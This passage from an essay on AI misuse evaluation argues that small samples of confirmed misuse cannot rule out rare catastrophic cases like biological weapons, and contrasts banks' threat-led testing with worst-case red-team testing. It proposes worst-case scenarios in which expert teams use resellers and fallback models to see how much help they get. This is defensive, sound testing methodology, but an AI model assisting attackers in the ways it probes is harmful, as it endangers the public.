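The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has confirmed 200 cases of misuse and none involved a biological weapon. If biological weapons cases made up 1.5 percent of all misuse, a random sample of 200 would still miss them about one time in twenty, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If each did a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary case, they would do about 15 times as much harm as all other misuse combined. Real records provide even less reassurance because they are not a random sample.

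In threat-led testing, banks must base scenarios on the attackers with the highest threat scores, not simply the most common ones. Testers may combine techniques that no single group has used together, and Scenario-X allows them to try something new. Sinha and colleagues likewise accept speculative threat models if they are thorough and grounded in reality. But a bank that runs the minimum of three scenarios must still base at least two of them on known threats.

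Threat-led and worst-case tests measure different things. A threat-led test checks whether the attackers a developer knows about could reach their goals, and whether anyone would notice. If they could, the problem is urgent, because those attackers already exist. Even if the system passes, the developer still knows little about attackers outside the scenarios. A worst-case test checks what the strongest attacker with a given kind of access could do. A system that fails it has a real weakness, but the developer doesn't know whether anyone will use it.

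A developer could reasonably keep the banks' proportions for fraud and ordinary hacking, because there are many cases to learn from. For biological weapons, it has good reason to reverse those proportions and build most scenarios around attackers it has never seen.

Intelligence can still make those scenarios more realistic. For example, a worst-case test could give an expert team access to the kinds of resellers and fallback models that Anthropic found in its biology cases, and measure how much help the team gets.
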